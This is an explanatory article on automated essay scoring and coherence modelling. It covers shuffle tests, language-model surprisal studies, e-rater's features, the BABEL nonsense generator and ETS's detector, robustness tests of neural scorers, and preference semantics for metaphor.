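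The network's marks agreed well with those of human markers, scoring 0.739 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But it ranked the original above its shuffled copy in only 43% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because it averages its internal representations over all the words of an essay before marking it, which loses most of the information about order. An entity grid got 72% with far less computing power.

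Farag and colleagues then trained a separate network to recognize shuffled groups of three sentences. It ranked original essays above their own shuffled copies in 94.6% of pairs, but the figure fell to 68.9% when each original was compared with the shuffled copies of all the essays. So the network was good at choosing between two versions of one essay and much worse at identifying which of two different essays was in order. A scoring engine has to compare different essays, since it has no shuffled copy of each one.

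Their final system trains the two networks together, one to predict the essay's mark and the other its coherence. If the predicted mark is much higher than the predicted coherence, the system flags the essay and gives it zero. It ranked 77% of the pairs correctly, wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the genuine essays, and agreed with human markers almost as well as before (0.724).

A year later, Liu, Xu and Zhu built a similar system in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019). Its first stage uses neural networks to score each essay for general quality, coherence and relevance to the question. Its second stage combines these three scores with hand-picked features such as essay length, word length and number of grammar errors. The researchers added a shuffled copy of every essay to the test set and measured how closely the system's scores agreed with the correct marks.

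| Scorer | With shuffled essays added | With off-topic essays added |
|---|---|---|
| Neural quality score alone | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Hand-picked features alone | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Full two-stage system | 0.651 | 0.883 |

The hand-picked features could not detect shuffled essays, because shuffling does not change an essay's length or its words. The full system detected off-topic essays more easily than shuffled ones, which fits the idea that an essay's vocabulary mostly reveals its topic but not whether it is in the right order.

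The large drop to about 0.12 depends on the researchers' choice of zero as the correct mark for a shuffled essay. Few teachers would give passage B zero, since everything in it is true and it is easy to repair. The experiment shows that the simpler scorers ignored order, but it provides little evidence about how many marks a badly ordered essay should lose. Both this system and that of Farag and colleagues learned from shuffled essays, so the objection of Laban and colleagues applies to them. They may be detecting shuffling rather than poor organization.

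### Finer kinds of incoherence

Shuffling damages many things at once, so it doesn't show which of them a model detects. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) therefore presents a set of tests that each change one thing. A language model passes an item if it assigns the incoherent version a higher average surprisal per word than the coherent one.

The smallest version of GPT-2 scored the original order of five-sentence stories higher than a shuffled order 86% of the time. But when Beyer and colleagues shuffled only the first four sentences and measured the surprisal of the last one, the figure fell to 50%. The model evidently did not use the order of the earlier sentences to predict the ending. The researchers also read through the items and found that the ending sometimes still made sense after the shuffled sentences, so even a perfect judge would not score 100%.

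Another test replaces the ending of a story. In one example, the narrator goes dancing with friends, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The sensible ending has the friends ask the narrator to stay home the next weekend, and the other has them keep inviting the narrator "as I am so much fun". GPT-2 picked the sensible endings 61% of the time. Both endings fit the topic, so choosing between them requires some understanding of how the friends would react.

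The test of connectives is most relevant to passage C, where the fault is in what follows "because". Beyer and colleagues took sentences from speeches in the European Parliament and exchanged one connective for another. GPT-2 preferred "since" to "although" in 96% of cases where "since" referred to time, but it preferred "as" to "although" in only 44% of cases where "as" introduced a reason. The second figure comes from a small number of sentences, but in general, links of time were easy and links of cause were hard. To see that "although" is wrong in place of a causal "as", a reader has to know that one thing would cause the other.

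Contradictions were also difficult. DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on conversations, should assign a lower probability to "i am a kindergarten teacher" from a speaker who has just claimed to be a nurse than from somebody else. It did so 59% of the time, although some of the supposed contradictions were doubtful, since a person can, for example, love art and also teach in a kindergarten.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

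GPT-2 is now old, and newer models routinely do much of what it could not. One line of work gives models explicit information about how sentences connect. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) links two sentences if they mention the same thing, as in the entity grid, or if a separate program identifies a *discourse relation* between them, such as cause, contrast or example. A neural network then receives the sentences and the links and rates the text's coherence as low, medium or high.

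Adding the links improved accuracy slightly. On a collection of emails, forum posts and reviews that experts had rated, a network given only the text got 60.1% right, and one also given both kinds of link got 63.2%. On essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 78.7%, but it was measured against each essay's overall grade rather than a rating of its coherence.

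Liu and Strube also asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely downloadable language model, to rate the texts directly. Without further training, it scored 40.9% on the emails, posts and reviews, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. Describing the links in the prompt raised the score to 46.9%. The model rated one rambling supermarket review as highly coherent because its points were "clearly stated and easy to follow", but rated it low when the prompt described the links.

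Neither kind of link would distinguish passage A from passage C. Both passages mention the same entities and use "because" to present a reason. A program that labels the relation as "cause" records only what the writer claims. It would need some information about metaphors to detect that the reason in C is bad.

Larger models do much better at putting sentences in order. In *BeDiscovER* (2025), a collection of tests of discourse understanding, Qwen3 models had to reorder the shuffled sentences of research abstracts. Accuracy rose from 22% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 70% for one with 14 billion. Letting the 14-billion model reason before answering added less than one percentage point. Some kinds of ordering depend entirely on facts, and the stronger models can already do these without error. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-5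 with high reasoning effort put all 43 US presidents it was given into chronological order. A list of names has no cohesive links, so the model must have relied on the dates.

Researchers still use the shuffle test. *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) includes it among its measures, and *No More Free Lunch* (2026) uses a much harder version, in which a model must put 50 shuffled passages from a book such as *Flatland* back in order.

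Contradictions are a better test of whether a model follows the meaning of a text. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human readers. The stories in each pair are almost identical, but in one, a sentence conflicts with something earlier, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. That sentence was more surprising to all six tested models in the contradictory story than in the coherent one. The researchers could also use a model's internal states at that sentence to identify which version it was reading, with at least 80% accuracy.

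The models did much worse when asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7. Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the six, gave them 6.47 and 4.61. So a contradiction can affect how a model processes a story without showing up in its final rating. These were open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, well behind the best models even then. The gap between the 7-billion and 70-billion models suggests that stronger models' ratings would reflect more of the contradictions.

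De Langis and colleagues also conclude that the models react more strongly when an event conflicts with its setting, such as rain in a desert, than when someone acts out of character. They infer that the models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on the story. Their figures for surprise support this only weakly. *Perplexity*, which rises with the average surprisal, increases by more points for conflicts with the setting, but it also starts higher. For Llama-3.1-70B it roughly doubles in both cases, from 16 to 31 for conflicts with the setting and from 6 to 12 for conflicts with character.

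The most detailed comparison is *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (September 2026). Liu, Zhu and colleagues damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways and also had a language model paraphrase the originals harmlessly. They then measured how far each altered set lay from a large collection of human writing, once with GPT-2's perplexity and once with the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open model, after a prompt that directs it to the coherence and order of the ideas. The numbers below are in standard deviations of the ordinary variation between sets of human texts, and are comparable only within a column.

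| Change to the passages | GPT-2 perplexity | Qwen3.5-27B internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction added | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | 358 |
| Words shuffled | 46.9 | 740 |

GPT-2's perplexity changed no more with a reversed cause or a contradiction than with a harmless paraphrase. This is compatible with the result of de Langis and colleagues, who used stronger models and measured only the sentence where the contradiction occurred. A few surprising words can barely change the average over a whole passage.

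The newer model's internal states separated all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase, though reversed causes still gave the weakest signal. In smaller models of the same family, the signal was weak for both reversed causes and contradictions. As one would expect, jumbled words are easiest to detect, then jumbled sentences, then faulty reasoning in well-formed sentences. However, the method compares whole collections of texts, so it can show that a set of essays contains more faulty reasoning than usual, but not which essays contain it.

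### Why a text in perfect order can still be wrong

Consider this short answer to a question about whales:

> Whales are fish. Like other fish, they breathe through gills. They therefore never need to come up for air.

Each sentence follows from the one before, "therefore" is in the right place, and no part contradicts another. Every sentence is also false.

A shuffle test cannot teach a program to detect false claims. The original and the shuffled copy make the same claims, so checking whether those claims are true does not help the program tell the two apart. The answer about whales would easily score higher than its shuffled copies, most of which begin with "they" or "like other fish".

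Tests for contradiction do not help either, because they detect conflicts between parts of a text, and this text conflicts with the facts about whales. They also miss the flaw in Passage C, which does not mention the facts that make its reason a bad one.

Likelihood can detect some of this, since a good language model assigns a lower probability to "Whales are fish" than to "Whales are mammals". But the model computes each word's probability based on the preceding words. Once the text has called whales fish, "gills" becomes more likely and "lungs" less so. The first false statement therefore gets a low probability, but later ones that agree with it get higher probabilities than they otherwise would. If the student corrects only the first sentence to "Whales are mammals", the answer becomes truer but less coherent, and a program that measures coherence should lower its score.

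## Scoring by weighted features, and the generated nonsense that scored well

Commercial scoring engines compute several features of an essay, weight each one and add up the results. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used its engine, e-rater, since 1999 and has published a good deal about it. Critics have also tried harder to fool it than any other engine, so there is unusually good evidence of how it works and how it fails.

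### What e-rater measures

The version that Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe has ten features.

| Feature | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors of each kind, plus one, divided by the number of words, then put on a logarithmic scale |
| Organization | How many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay are present |
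| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How common the essay's words are in general English |
| Word length | The average number of letters in a word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Cosine similarity between the essay's words and the words of earlier essays at each mark from 1 to 6 |

To find grammar errors, the program looks for pairs of neighbouring words that occur much less often in edited English than their separate frequencies would suggest. To judge organization, it labels each part of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion, which it learned to do from essays that people had labelled. It then compares the essay with a minimal one that has an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion. Missing parts lower the score, but in this version of the program a fourth main point does not raise it.

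The program then combines the features:

mark = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which an essay's value for a feature lies above or below the average, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. Each w is a weight, and a and b put the result on the same scale as human marks. The weights usually come from a linear regression on human marks, as they did for Page's thirty proxes. Attali and Burstein also allow experts to set the weights by hand.

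Organization and development have the largest weights. The two topic features together account for about 15% of the total weight, and ETS found it could omit them. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, compared versions of e-rater on essays from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American graduate school admissions test. In essays arguing for a position, one human rater's marks correlated at .74 with a second rater's, at .79 with a version that ignored topic words, and at .80 with one that included them. ETS therefore adopted a version without the topic features for the GRE.

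Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani conclude that human raters did not give content much weight in these tests. But their "content" features measure only which words an essay uses, so they would not reflect how much a rater cared about whether an argument was sound. Passages A, B and C get the same values on these features, and on the features for vocabulary and word length. The grammar check should find no errors in C.

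### Experts try to fool the engine

Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, its researchers recruited 27 writers to try to trick it, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001, *Stumping E-Rater*). The researchers told the writers how the engine worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked each of them for essays that it would mark higher than they deserved and essays that it would mark lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what the writers intended, also marked the essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

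The writers produced 63 essays and found it much easier to raise e-rater's mark than to lower it. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, and for eight of those e-rater's mark exceeded the readers' average by two points or more. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did. E-rater's marks correlated with the two readers' at .42 and .37, while the readers' marks correlated with each other at .82. Most of the writers were trying to make e-rater fail, so these figures don't measure its performance on ordinary essays.

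Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) report in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* that the most successful entry was one paragraph repeated 37 times. Other writers succeeded with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences.

ETS responded by adding more *advisories*, flags that warn that e-rater's mark may be unreliable. In a 2014 summary of the study, Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters. Other advisories cover essays that are off topic, too short or too long. None of the advisories that ETS describes covers faulty logic, which is harder to flag than repetition or length because it can't easily be counted.

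### The BABEL generator

Defenders of scoring engines could still say that expert writers might fool a machine but students could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman describes testing this with "something less intelligent than any student", another computer. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in four weeks, meeting once a week.

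The user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL writes an essay of about 500 words. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, note that nobody has described the program in detail, but it uses the Dada engine, which produces random text from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences. One rule might form a sentence from a keyword, the words "will always be a part of" and a noun, while another lists the nouns. The program picks rules and fills in the gaps at random.

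The same sentence frames therefore recur from essay to essay. Something "will always be a part of" something else, or "lies in the realm of" one field of study and another. Passage D takes both frames from BABEL, but BABEL fills them with much rarer words and produces questions such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

The rare words are there because e-rater rewards them. Here is D again in longer words:

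> Metaphor will invariably be a constituent of Juliet. The luminary is a metaphor, because an individual resides in the realm of the universe. The utterance gyrates around the firmament.

The average word now has 5.2 letters, compared with 3.9 in D and 4.2 in passage A. This version would score higher than A on both the vocabulary and word-length features, although it makes no more sense than D.

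Perelman submitted BABEL essays to ScoreItNow, a paid website where students could practise for the GRE and get marks from e-rater. The engine accepted up to 1,000 words, so for many submissions he generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. He got marks for 38 essays, half arguing for a position and half analysing somebody else's argument.

| Length of essay | Number of essays | Mark of 6 | Mark of 5 | Mark of 4 |
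|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950–999 words | 21 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Under 950 words | 17 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

Sixteen essays got the top mark, and all but two of them were between 950 and 999 words long. The lowest mark was a 4, which went to four essays, all under 540 words. The website's comments on the top essays included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". Another essay, at 1,071 words, got no mark and an advisory that it was too long.

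Since the same program wrote all the essays, length is the most likely reason some scored a 6 and others a 5. Longer essays have more paragraphs, and Perelman reports that by this time e-rater measured organization by counting units such as paragraphs. The error features probably also favored longer essays. Because e-rater adds one to every error count, an error-free essay of 1,000 words gets half the error rate of one with 500 words.

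Rewarding length makes some sense with honest students, although BABEL can produce long essays that contain no ideas. When ETS checked a sample of real GRE essays that e-rater had flagged as too long, most had between 800 and 1,000 words. Of those, 35% of the essays arguing for a position and 74% of the essays analysing an argument had the top mark, according to *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012).

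### ETS builds a detector

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a far larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays in answer to 100 questions from five writing tasks: two from a test for graduate school, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5 and raised no advisory on any of them. The 2016 version, which had new features for discourse coherence, grammaticality and the use of sources, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks. But the scores hardly changed on the teachers' test, and did not change at all on a task that asks students to summarize and compare two sources.

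The researchers then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from essays that students had written in good faith. They used e-rater's own features in a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each classify an essay through a series of tests on its features. The forest's result is the most common classification among the trees. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose student essays with a spread of e-rater marks similar to that of the BABEL essays. The classifier made no errors on 41,260 test essays.

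To check whether the detector would wrongly flag honest students' work, Cahill and colleagues also ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90, all of which human markers had already scored low. The markers had judged 58 of them unscorable or worth 0, given 31 a mark of 1, and given one a 2.

These are excellent results for a BABEL detector. They are much weaker evidence that e-rater can recognize nonsense in general, because the same generator produced all the nonsense in both the training and test data. The researchers' statistics show which features distinguished the BABEL essays. For each feature, they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two groups of essays have the same distribution of values and 1 when their values do not overlap.

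| Feature | Separation of BABEL essays from student essays, lowest and highest of the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Rarity of vocabulary | 1.00 on all five |
| Grammaticality (how usual the word sequences are) | 0.97–1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Collocations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
| Organization | 0.39–0.77 |
| Development | 0.26–0.77 |
| Discourse coherence | 0.22–0.88 |
| Mechanics | 0.21–0.37 |

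The features that separate the groups almost perfectly concern rare words, long words and unusual word combinations. Discourse coherence, the feature whose name best describes what is wrong with a BABEL essay, separates them far less well. On the argument-analysis task, it reaches only 0.22, about the same as the feature for spelling and punctuation.

So the detector recognizes BABEL's style. Nonsense written in everyday words, like passage D, would not stand out by its vocabulary. The grammaticality feature might still catch it, since "the line turns around the star" is not a common sequence of words, but Cahill and colleagues did not test such essays.

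E-rater gave 4s and 5s to essays whose vocabulary was unlike that of any student in the sample because a linear regression keeps raising the mark as a positively weighted feature increases, however extreme its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organization has a weight of 0.3, development 0.2, the error features 0.3 together, and vocabulary and word length 0.1 each. The average mark is 3.7, and each unit of the weighted sum is worth 1.3 marks. An essay that is one standard deviation above average on everything except development, where it is half a standard deviation above, has a weighted sum of 0.9 and a mark of 4.9. If its vocabulary and word length are instead five standard deviations above average, the sum is 1.7 and the mark is 5.9. A person would see such a vocabulary as a warning sign, and a random forest can learn to lower the mark when a value passes a certain point.

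### Do the words belong together?

Cahill and colleagues knew that their classifier was specific to BABEL, and they looked for a more general measure of nonsense. Their idea was that the words of a sensible essay tend to be related in meaning, while BABEL throws together words that have nothing to do with each other. The measure works as follows:

1. Remove any numbers and the 54 words on a stop list.
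2. Look up a vector for each remaining word. The researchers used word2vec, an early embedding method whose vectors came from 100 billion words of news.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of words in the essay.
4. Take the average.

An essay with n counted words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, so one with 200 has 19,900 pairs. The average was lower for BABEL essays on all five tasks.

| Task | BABEL essays | Student essays | Separation |
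|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for a position (graduate test) | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.90 |
| Analyse an argument (graduate test) | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.94 |
| Argue for a position (teachers' test) | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| Give an opinion (English test) | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.98 |
| Summarize two sources (English test) | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.60 |

On the first four tasks, a simple cutoff would separate nearly all the BABEL essays from the students'. On the summary task, the two groups overlap a good deal because the students' essays score much lower than usual, while BABEL's average is the same as on the opinion task.

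Cahill and colleagues do not explain this, but the task may be the reason. Students writing an opinion essay choose their subject matter and tend to stay within it, whereas students writing a summary have to report whatever the two sources discuss. One essay in the study, about a flatworm that has invaded Europe, mixes words about predators and pest control with words about a teacher, a lecture and a reading passage. The task brings these words together, but they seldom appear together in the news. A cutoff strict enough to flag BABEL's essays on this task would also flag many honest summaries.

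The measure also ignores word order, so it gives passages A and C the same value. It is not much help with D either, because "metaphor", "Juliet", "sun" and "star" are about as closely related in D as they are in A. Because it averages over the whole essay, a single bad sentence changes it little. In an essay with 200 counted words, a sentence with eight of them affects only about 8% of the pairs. The researchers say that an essay with a little nonsense among reasonable text would be harder to identify than a BABEL essay, and they propose looking for verbs that do not fit their subjects or objects.

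### Could a student do the same?

One of ETS's two answers to BABEL is that a person also reads the essay. In *E-rater® as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, Monaghan and Bridgeman agree with critics that clever nonsense can fool a scoring engine, but point out that this criticism assumes no person reads the essay too. In the GRE procedure that Ramineni and colleagues describe, e-rater only checked the human mark. If the two differed by more than half a point, a second person read the essay, and the final mark was the average of the two human marks. By 2020, according to Perelman, ETS was averaging the human mark with e-rater's when the two closely agreed. Under either rule, an essay with a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a human reader would go to a second reader, and e-rater's 6 would not count.

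The other answer is that no student would write like BABEL in an exam. Perelman agrees, and argues that the detector therefore "solves a problem that does not exist". He built BABEL as an extreme demonstration. He worries that students can learn to use the same tricks to a lesser degree, by memorizing long words, doubling up adverbs and writing as much as possible. He expects that a detector for pure BABEL will not flag their essays.

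There is some evidence that students are taught to write for e-rater. ETS's researchers found that it scored essays from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did on the GRE task of arguing for a position. They suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, since students who recite long memorized passages produce correct, well-organized text that a human reader may find slightly off the point. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, by a test-preparation teacher, describes students learning a sentence that begins "To begin with", followed by a blank and a claim about improving one's physical condition, on the theory that an argument about health can support almost any position. A blogger at PowerScore, a test-preparation company, compared the main ideas in an essay that had received a 5 with those in a model essay and thought that one more paragraph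 would probably have earned a 6 from e-rater. The blogger doubted that a human reader would have scored it as generously.

One essay that the BABEL detector flagged may be another example. The writer says the flatworm has no "characteristic predators" and explains why some methods "do not fill in as takes after". Someone seems to have taken a text that said "natural predators" and "do not work, as follows" and replaced the words with supposed synonyms. This is only one essay, but it suggests that some students try a crude version of BABEL's method.

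The evidence that such tricks work is more mixed. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bejar and others at ETS that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater mark. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. That is fair, but a student under time pressure might not manage many more. Length is probably the more useful trick, since it visibly affected BABEL's marks and is easier to learn than a list of rare words. Neither side tested the most important case, a real student's essay with substantial padding or nonsense.

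### Neural scorers

E-rater's weakness could be limited to scoring systems that use hand-picked features and linear formulas. By 2020, researchers had built neural scoring engines that process the whole essay and learn their own features, and two related studies tested whether these were harder to fool.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, compared five engines. EASE uses hand-picked features, and the other four are neural, including the two-stage system by Liu, Xu and Zhu that had learned to recognize shuffled and off-topic essays. The researchers gave each engine BABEL essays on eight questions from a public collection of American school essays. The table shows each engine's average mark over the eight questions, where 0% is the lowest possible mark and 100% the highest.

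| Engine | Average mark for BABEL essays |
|---|---|
| SkipFlow (neural, designed to capture coherence) | 34% |
| LSTM network (neural) | 45% |
| EASE (hand-picked features) | 65% |
| Memory network (neural, compares essays with stored examples) | 81% |
| Two-stage system (neural, plus hand-picked features) | 92% |

All of these essays deserved 0%. The neural engines include both the best and the worst of the five, so switching to neural networks did not by itself solve the problem. The most striking result is that the two-stage system gave BABEL essays almost full marks, as we would expect if it had learned to recognize particular kinds of damage rather than to judge whether an essay makes sense.

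Kabra and colleagues also altered 2,600 real essays. They deleted sentences, shuffled them, or inserted song lyrics, speeches, and true or false claims, changing up to a quarter of the text. EASE marked about 80% of the altered essays higher than the originals. The memory network raised about half the marks and lowered the rest, roughly what chance would produce. By contrast, the LSTM network lowered the marks of about 91% of the essays with added material.

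When the added material was false, EASE and the memory network still raised the marks of about half the essays. All five engines gave slightly lower marks for added falsehoods than for added truths. Kabra and colleagues think this is because most of the engines use word embeddings, which contain some information about the world.

The researchers then asked 200 people to mark some of the essays.

| Change to the essay | People who gave a lower mark | Average drop in the mark |
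|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 69% | 24% |
| Added falsehoods | 80% | 24% |
| Added truths, unrelated to the question | 89% | 29% |
| Added song lyrics | 92% | 33% |
| Damaged grammar | 91% | 40% |

People were clearly better than most engines at noticing that something was wrong. But they were survey volunteers rather than trained examiners, and some saw the original essay's mark before giving their own. The researchers had also picked the kinds of changes that the engines handled badly.

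The results for truths and falsehoods also complicate the study a little. People took off more for irrelevant truths than for irrelevant falsehoods, and their most common reasons for marking down the falsehoods were relevance and organization. A false statement inserted at random mainly interrupts the essay. Passage C is a better test of whether a marker checks the truth, because its false claim is on topic and in the right place.

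### Essays as word soup

Parekh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the other study, looked inside two of the neural engines, SkipFlow and the memory network, to find out which words earned the marks. They used a method called *integrated gradients*. It starts from an empty essay, which should get a mark of 0, gradually turns it into the real one, and records how much each word contributes to the rising mark along the way:

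contribution of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the engine, x is the real essay as a list of numbers, b is the empty essay, and α runs from 0 (the empty essay) to 1 (the real essay). The contributions add up to the essay's mark, so one can rank the words by how much they matter.

The researchers then kept only the highest-ranking words. On average, SkipFlow needed 31% of an essay's words to give a mark within one point of the original, and the memory network needed 51%. One essay scored 20 out of 30 from SkipFlow and 18 from the memory network. Cut to 40% of its words, the essay was unreadable but scored 21 and 18.

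Word order also mattered very little. Shuffling all the words of an essay changed SkipFlow's marks by about 7% and the memory network's by about 1%. SkipFlow's marks changed more because it relied mostly on the first third of the essay, not because it followed the argument. Shuffling changed which words fell in that third. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring, because the marks depend on which words an essay contains and very little on their order.

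Two engines with thousands of learned parameters had therefore ended up close to a method that counts words. They were trained on essays by real students, who hardly ever write words in random order. The words alone predicted the marks well enough that the engines didn't have to learn how the words fit together in sentences.

The study's title comes from a test in which the researchers added false statements such as "the world is flat" to essays. In one example, a false statement at the start of an essay raised SkipFlow's mark from 24 to 25 out of 30 and left the memory network's at 18. Neither engine penalized the falsehood, but it is unclear whether SkipFlow rewarded it. Any extra sentence might have earned the point, and Parekh and colleagues did not add "the world is round" to the same essay for comparison.

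They also ran 15 BABEL essays through both engines and found that the memory network counted rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" against an essay and common ones such as "celebration" in its favour. It still gave one of the essays 18 out of 30. So BABEL can get decent marks even from an engine that penalises its vocabulary, and a detector that looks for rare words would address only one of the ways nonsense succeeds.

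### What ETS uses now

E-rater is still in use. In January 2026, ETS's website described it as an engine that scores essays and gives feedback on them. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), trained raters and e-rater both scored GRE essays written by language models. ETS writes in its account of that study, *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring*, that automated scoring often relies on features such as grammar, usage, mechanics, style and organization, which is much the same list as in 2006. Elsewhere, large language models now supplement the traditional engines, according to an overview of AI in large-scale testing by NCIEA (2026).

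The role of human readers has changed more than the features have. According to ETS's *Trust as a Product Feature*, on its website in August 2026, people alone score some of its tests, AI alone scores others, and both score the rest. It is hard to find out which tests are scored which way. TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring* quotes an ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" while human raters review a sample. The blogger thinks this refers to the TOEFL, where a person and a machine had traditionally marked every response, but admits the wording is vague.

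This weakens the better of ETS's two answers to BABEL. If a person reads every essay, an engine that gives gibberish a 6 does little harm. If people read only a sample, most essays depend on the engine and its advisories, and the BABEL advisory was designed to catch one program's style. Powers and colleagues warned in 2001 that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only marker in an important test.

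## Telling a metaphor from a meaningless sentence

A more general check than ETS's BABEL detector would test whether each sentence makes sense. The verb "drink" normally takes a living subject and a liquid object, and the adjective "boisterous" normally describes people or something they do. Linguists call such expectations *selectional preferences*, or *selection restrictions* if they treat them as strict rules. Cahill and colleagues propose looking for verbs whose subjects or objects violate these preferences. They think this search could also catch subtler nonsense that a student might really submit.

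One BABEL essay contains the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Nobody can be boisterous to gluttony, because gluttony is not a person. The researchers' plainer version, "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?", is just as bad, so the rare words are not the problem. But "Juliet is the sun" is also a violation, because Juliet is a girl and the sun is a star. The check would therefore flag both that line and passage A's explanation of it, since nobody's world literally turns around a girl. Passage D has perhaps one or two more violations than A, which is a weak basis for failing D and passing A.

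### Preferences instead of rules

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, had worked on this difficulty since the 1970s. The linguists Katz and Postal had treated selection restrictions as strict, so that any reading of a sentence that broke one was ill-formed. In Wilks's *preference semantics*, a program compares the possible readings and keeps the one that fits best. Fass and Wilks, in *Preference Semantics, Ill-Formedness, and Metaphor*, a paper of 1983, give a simplified dictionary entry for "drink":

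`((*ANI SUBJ) (((FLOW STUFF) OBJE) (MOVE CAUSE)))`

The entry describes drinking as causing something to move, preferably with an animate subject and a flowing substance as the object.

The program uses such entries to choose between meanings. In "The policeman interrogated the crook", the crook could be a criminal or a shepherd's staff. "Interrogate" prefers a human subject and a human object. The criminal reading satisfies both preferences and the staff reading only one, so the program picks the criminal. "The car drank gasoline" violates a preference, but the program accepts it because no reading is better.

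Fass and Wilks consider such violations the norm in English. If they are right, the check that Cahill and colleagues propose would flag many honest essays, including any with phrases like "prices climbed" or "the plan collapsed".

A program that tolerates violated preferences will also accept "The idea drank the heart". Fass and Wilks acknowledge that a violation does not show whether a sentence is a metaphor or its words simply do not fit. In their example, "That chopper drinks gasoline", "chopper" could mean a helicopter or an axe. Neither is alive, so both readings violate the verb's preference for a living subject, and the program cannot choose between them.

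One remedy, proposed by Van Eynde, reclassifies a vehicle as animate when its verb prefers an animate subject. This rule selects the helicopter, but it would also accept a sentence about a car knitting a scarf. Another remedy, from Wilks's earlier work, looks up stored facts about cars, finds that they consume gasoline, and replaces "drink" with "consume".

A program that recognizes a metaphor must also determine how far it extends. If it handles "The car drinks gasoline and does not work well" by reclassifying the car as a living thing, it will mistranslate the second half into French, choosing *travaille*, which is used for people working, over *marche*, which is used for machines. But in "The car drank gasoline and purred to itself", the metaphor continues into the second half. Fass and Wilks therefore keep both versions of the car. In the second clause, the program tries the ordinary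 car first and uses the living one only if the ordinary one does not fit.

They leave out metaphors that join two nouns, such as "Juliet is the sun", but one can apply the procedure to the four passages by hand. In passage A, "Juliet is a person" fits the ordinary Juliet. In passage C, "Juliet is a star" doesn't, so the program would check it against the Juliet it had reclassified as a star. The clause fits that Juliet, so the program would accept this false reason as more of the same metaphor.

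### Looking for an analogy

Dan Fass later wrote a program, meta5, to separate metaphor from nonsense. In *met*, Fass (1991) sorts short sentences into four kinds. A *literal* sentence satisfies its verb's preferences. In *metonymy*, a word stands for something related to it, as when "The ham sandwich is waiting for his check" refers to the customer who ordered it. A *metaphor* contains what Fass calls a relevant analogy, which an *anomaly* lacks.

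The program has a dictionary of just over 500 word senses. Each entry gives the kind of thing the word names and a few short facts about it, for example that a car uses gasoline. The program runs three tests in order.

| Test | "The car drank gasoline" | "The idea drank the heart" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the subject the kind of thing the verb prefers? If so, the sentence is literal. | No. "Drink" prefers an animal, and a car is a motor vehicle. | No. An idea is not an animal. |
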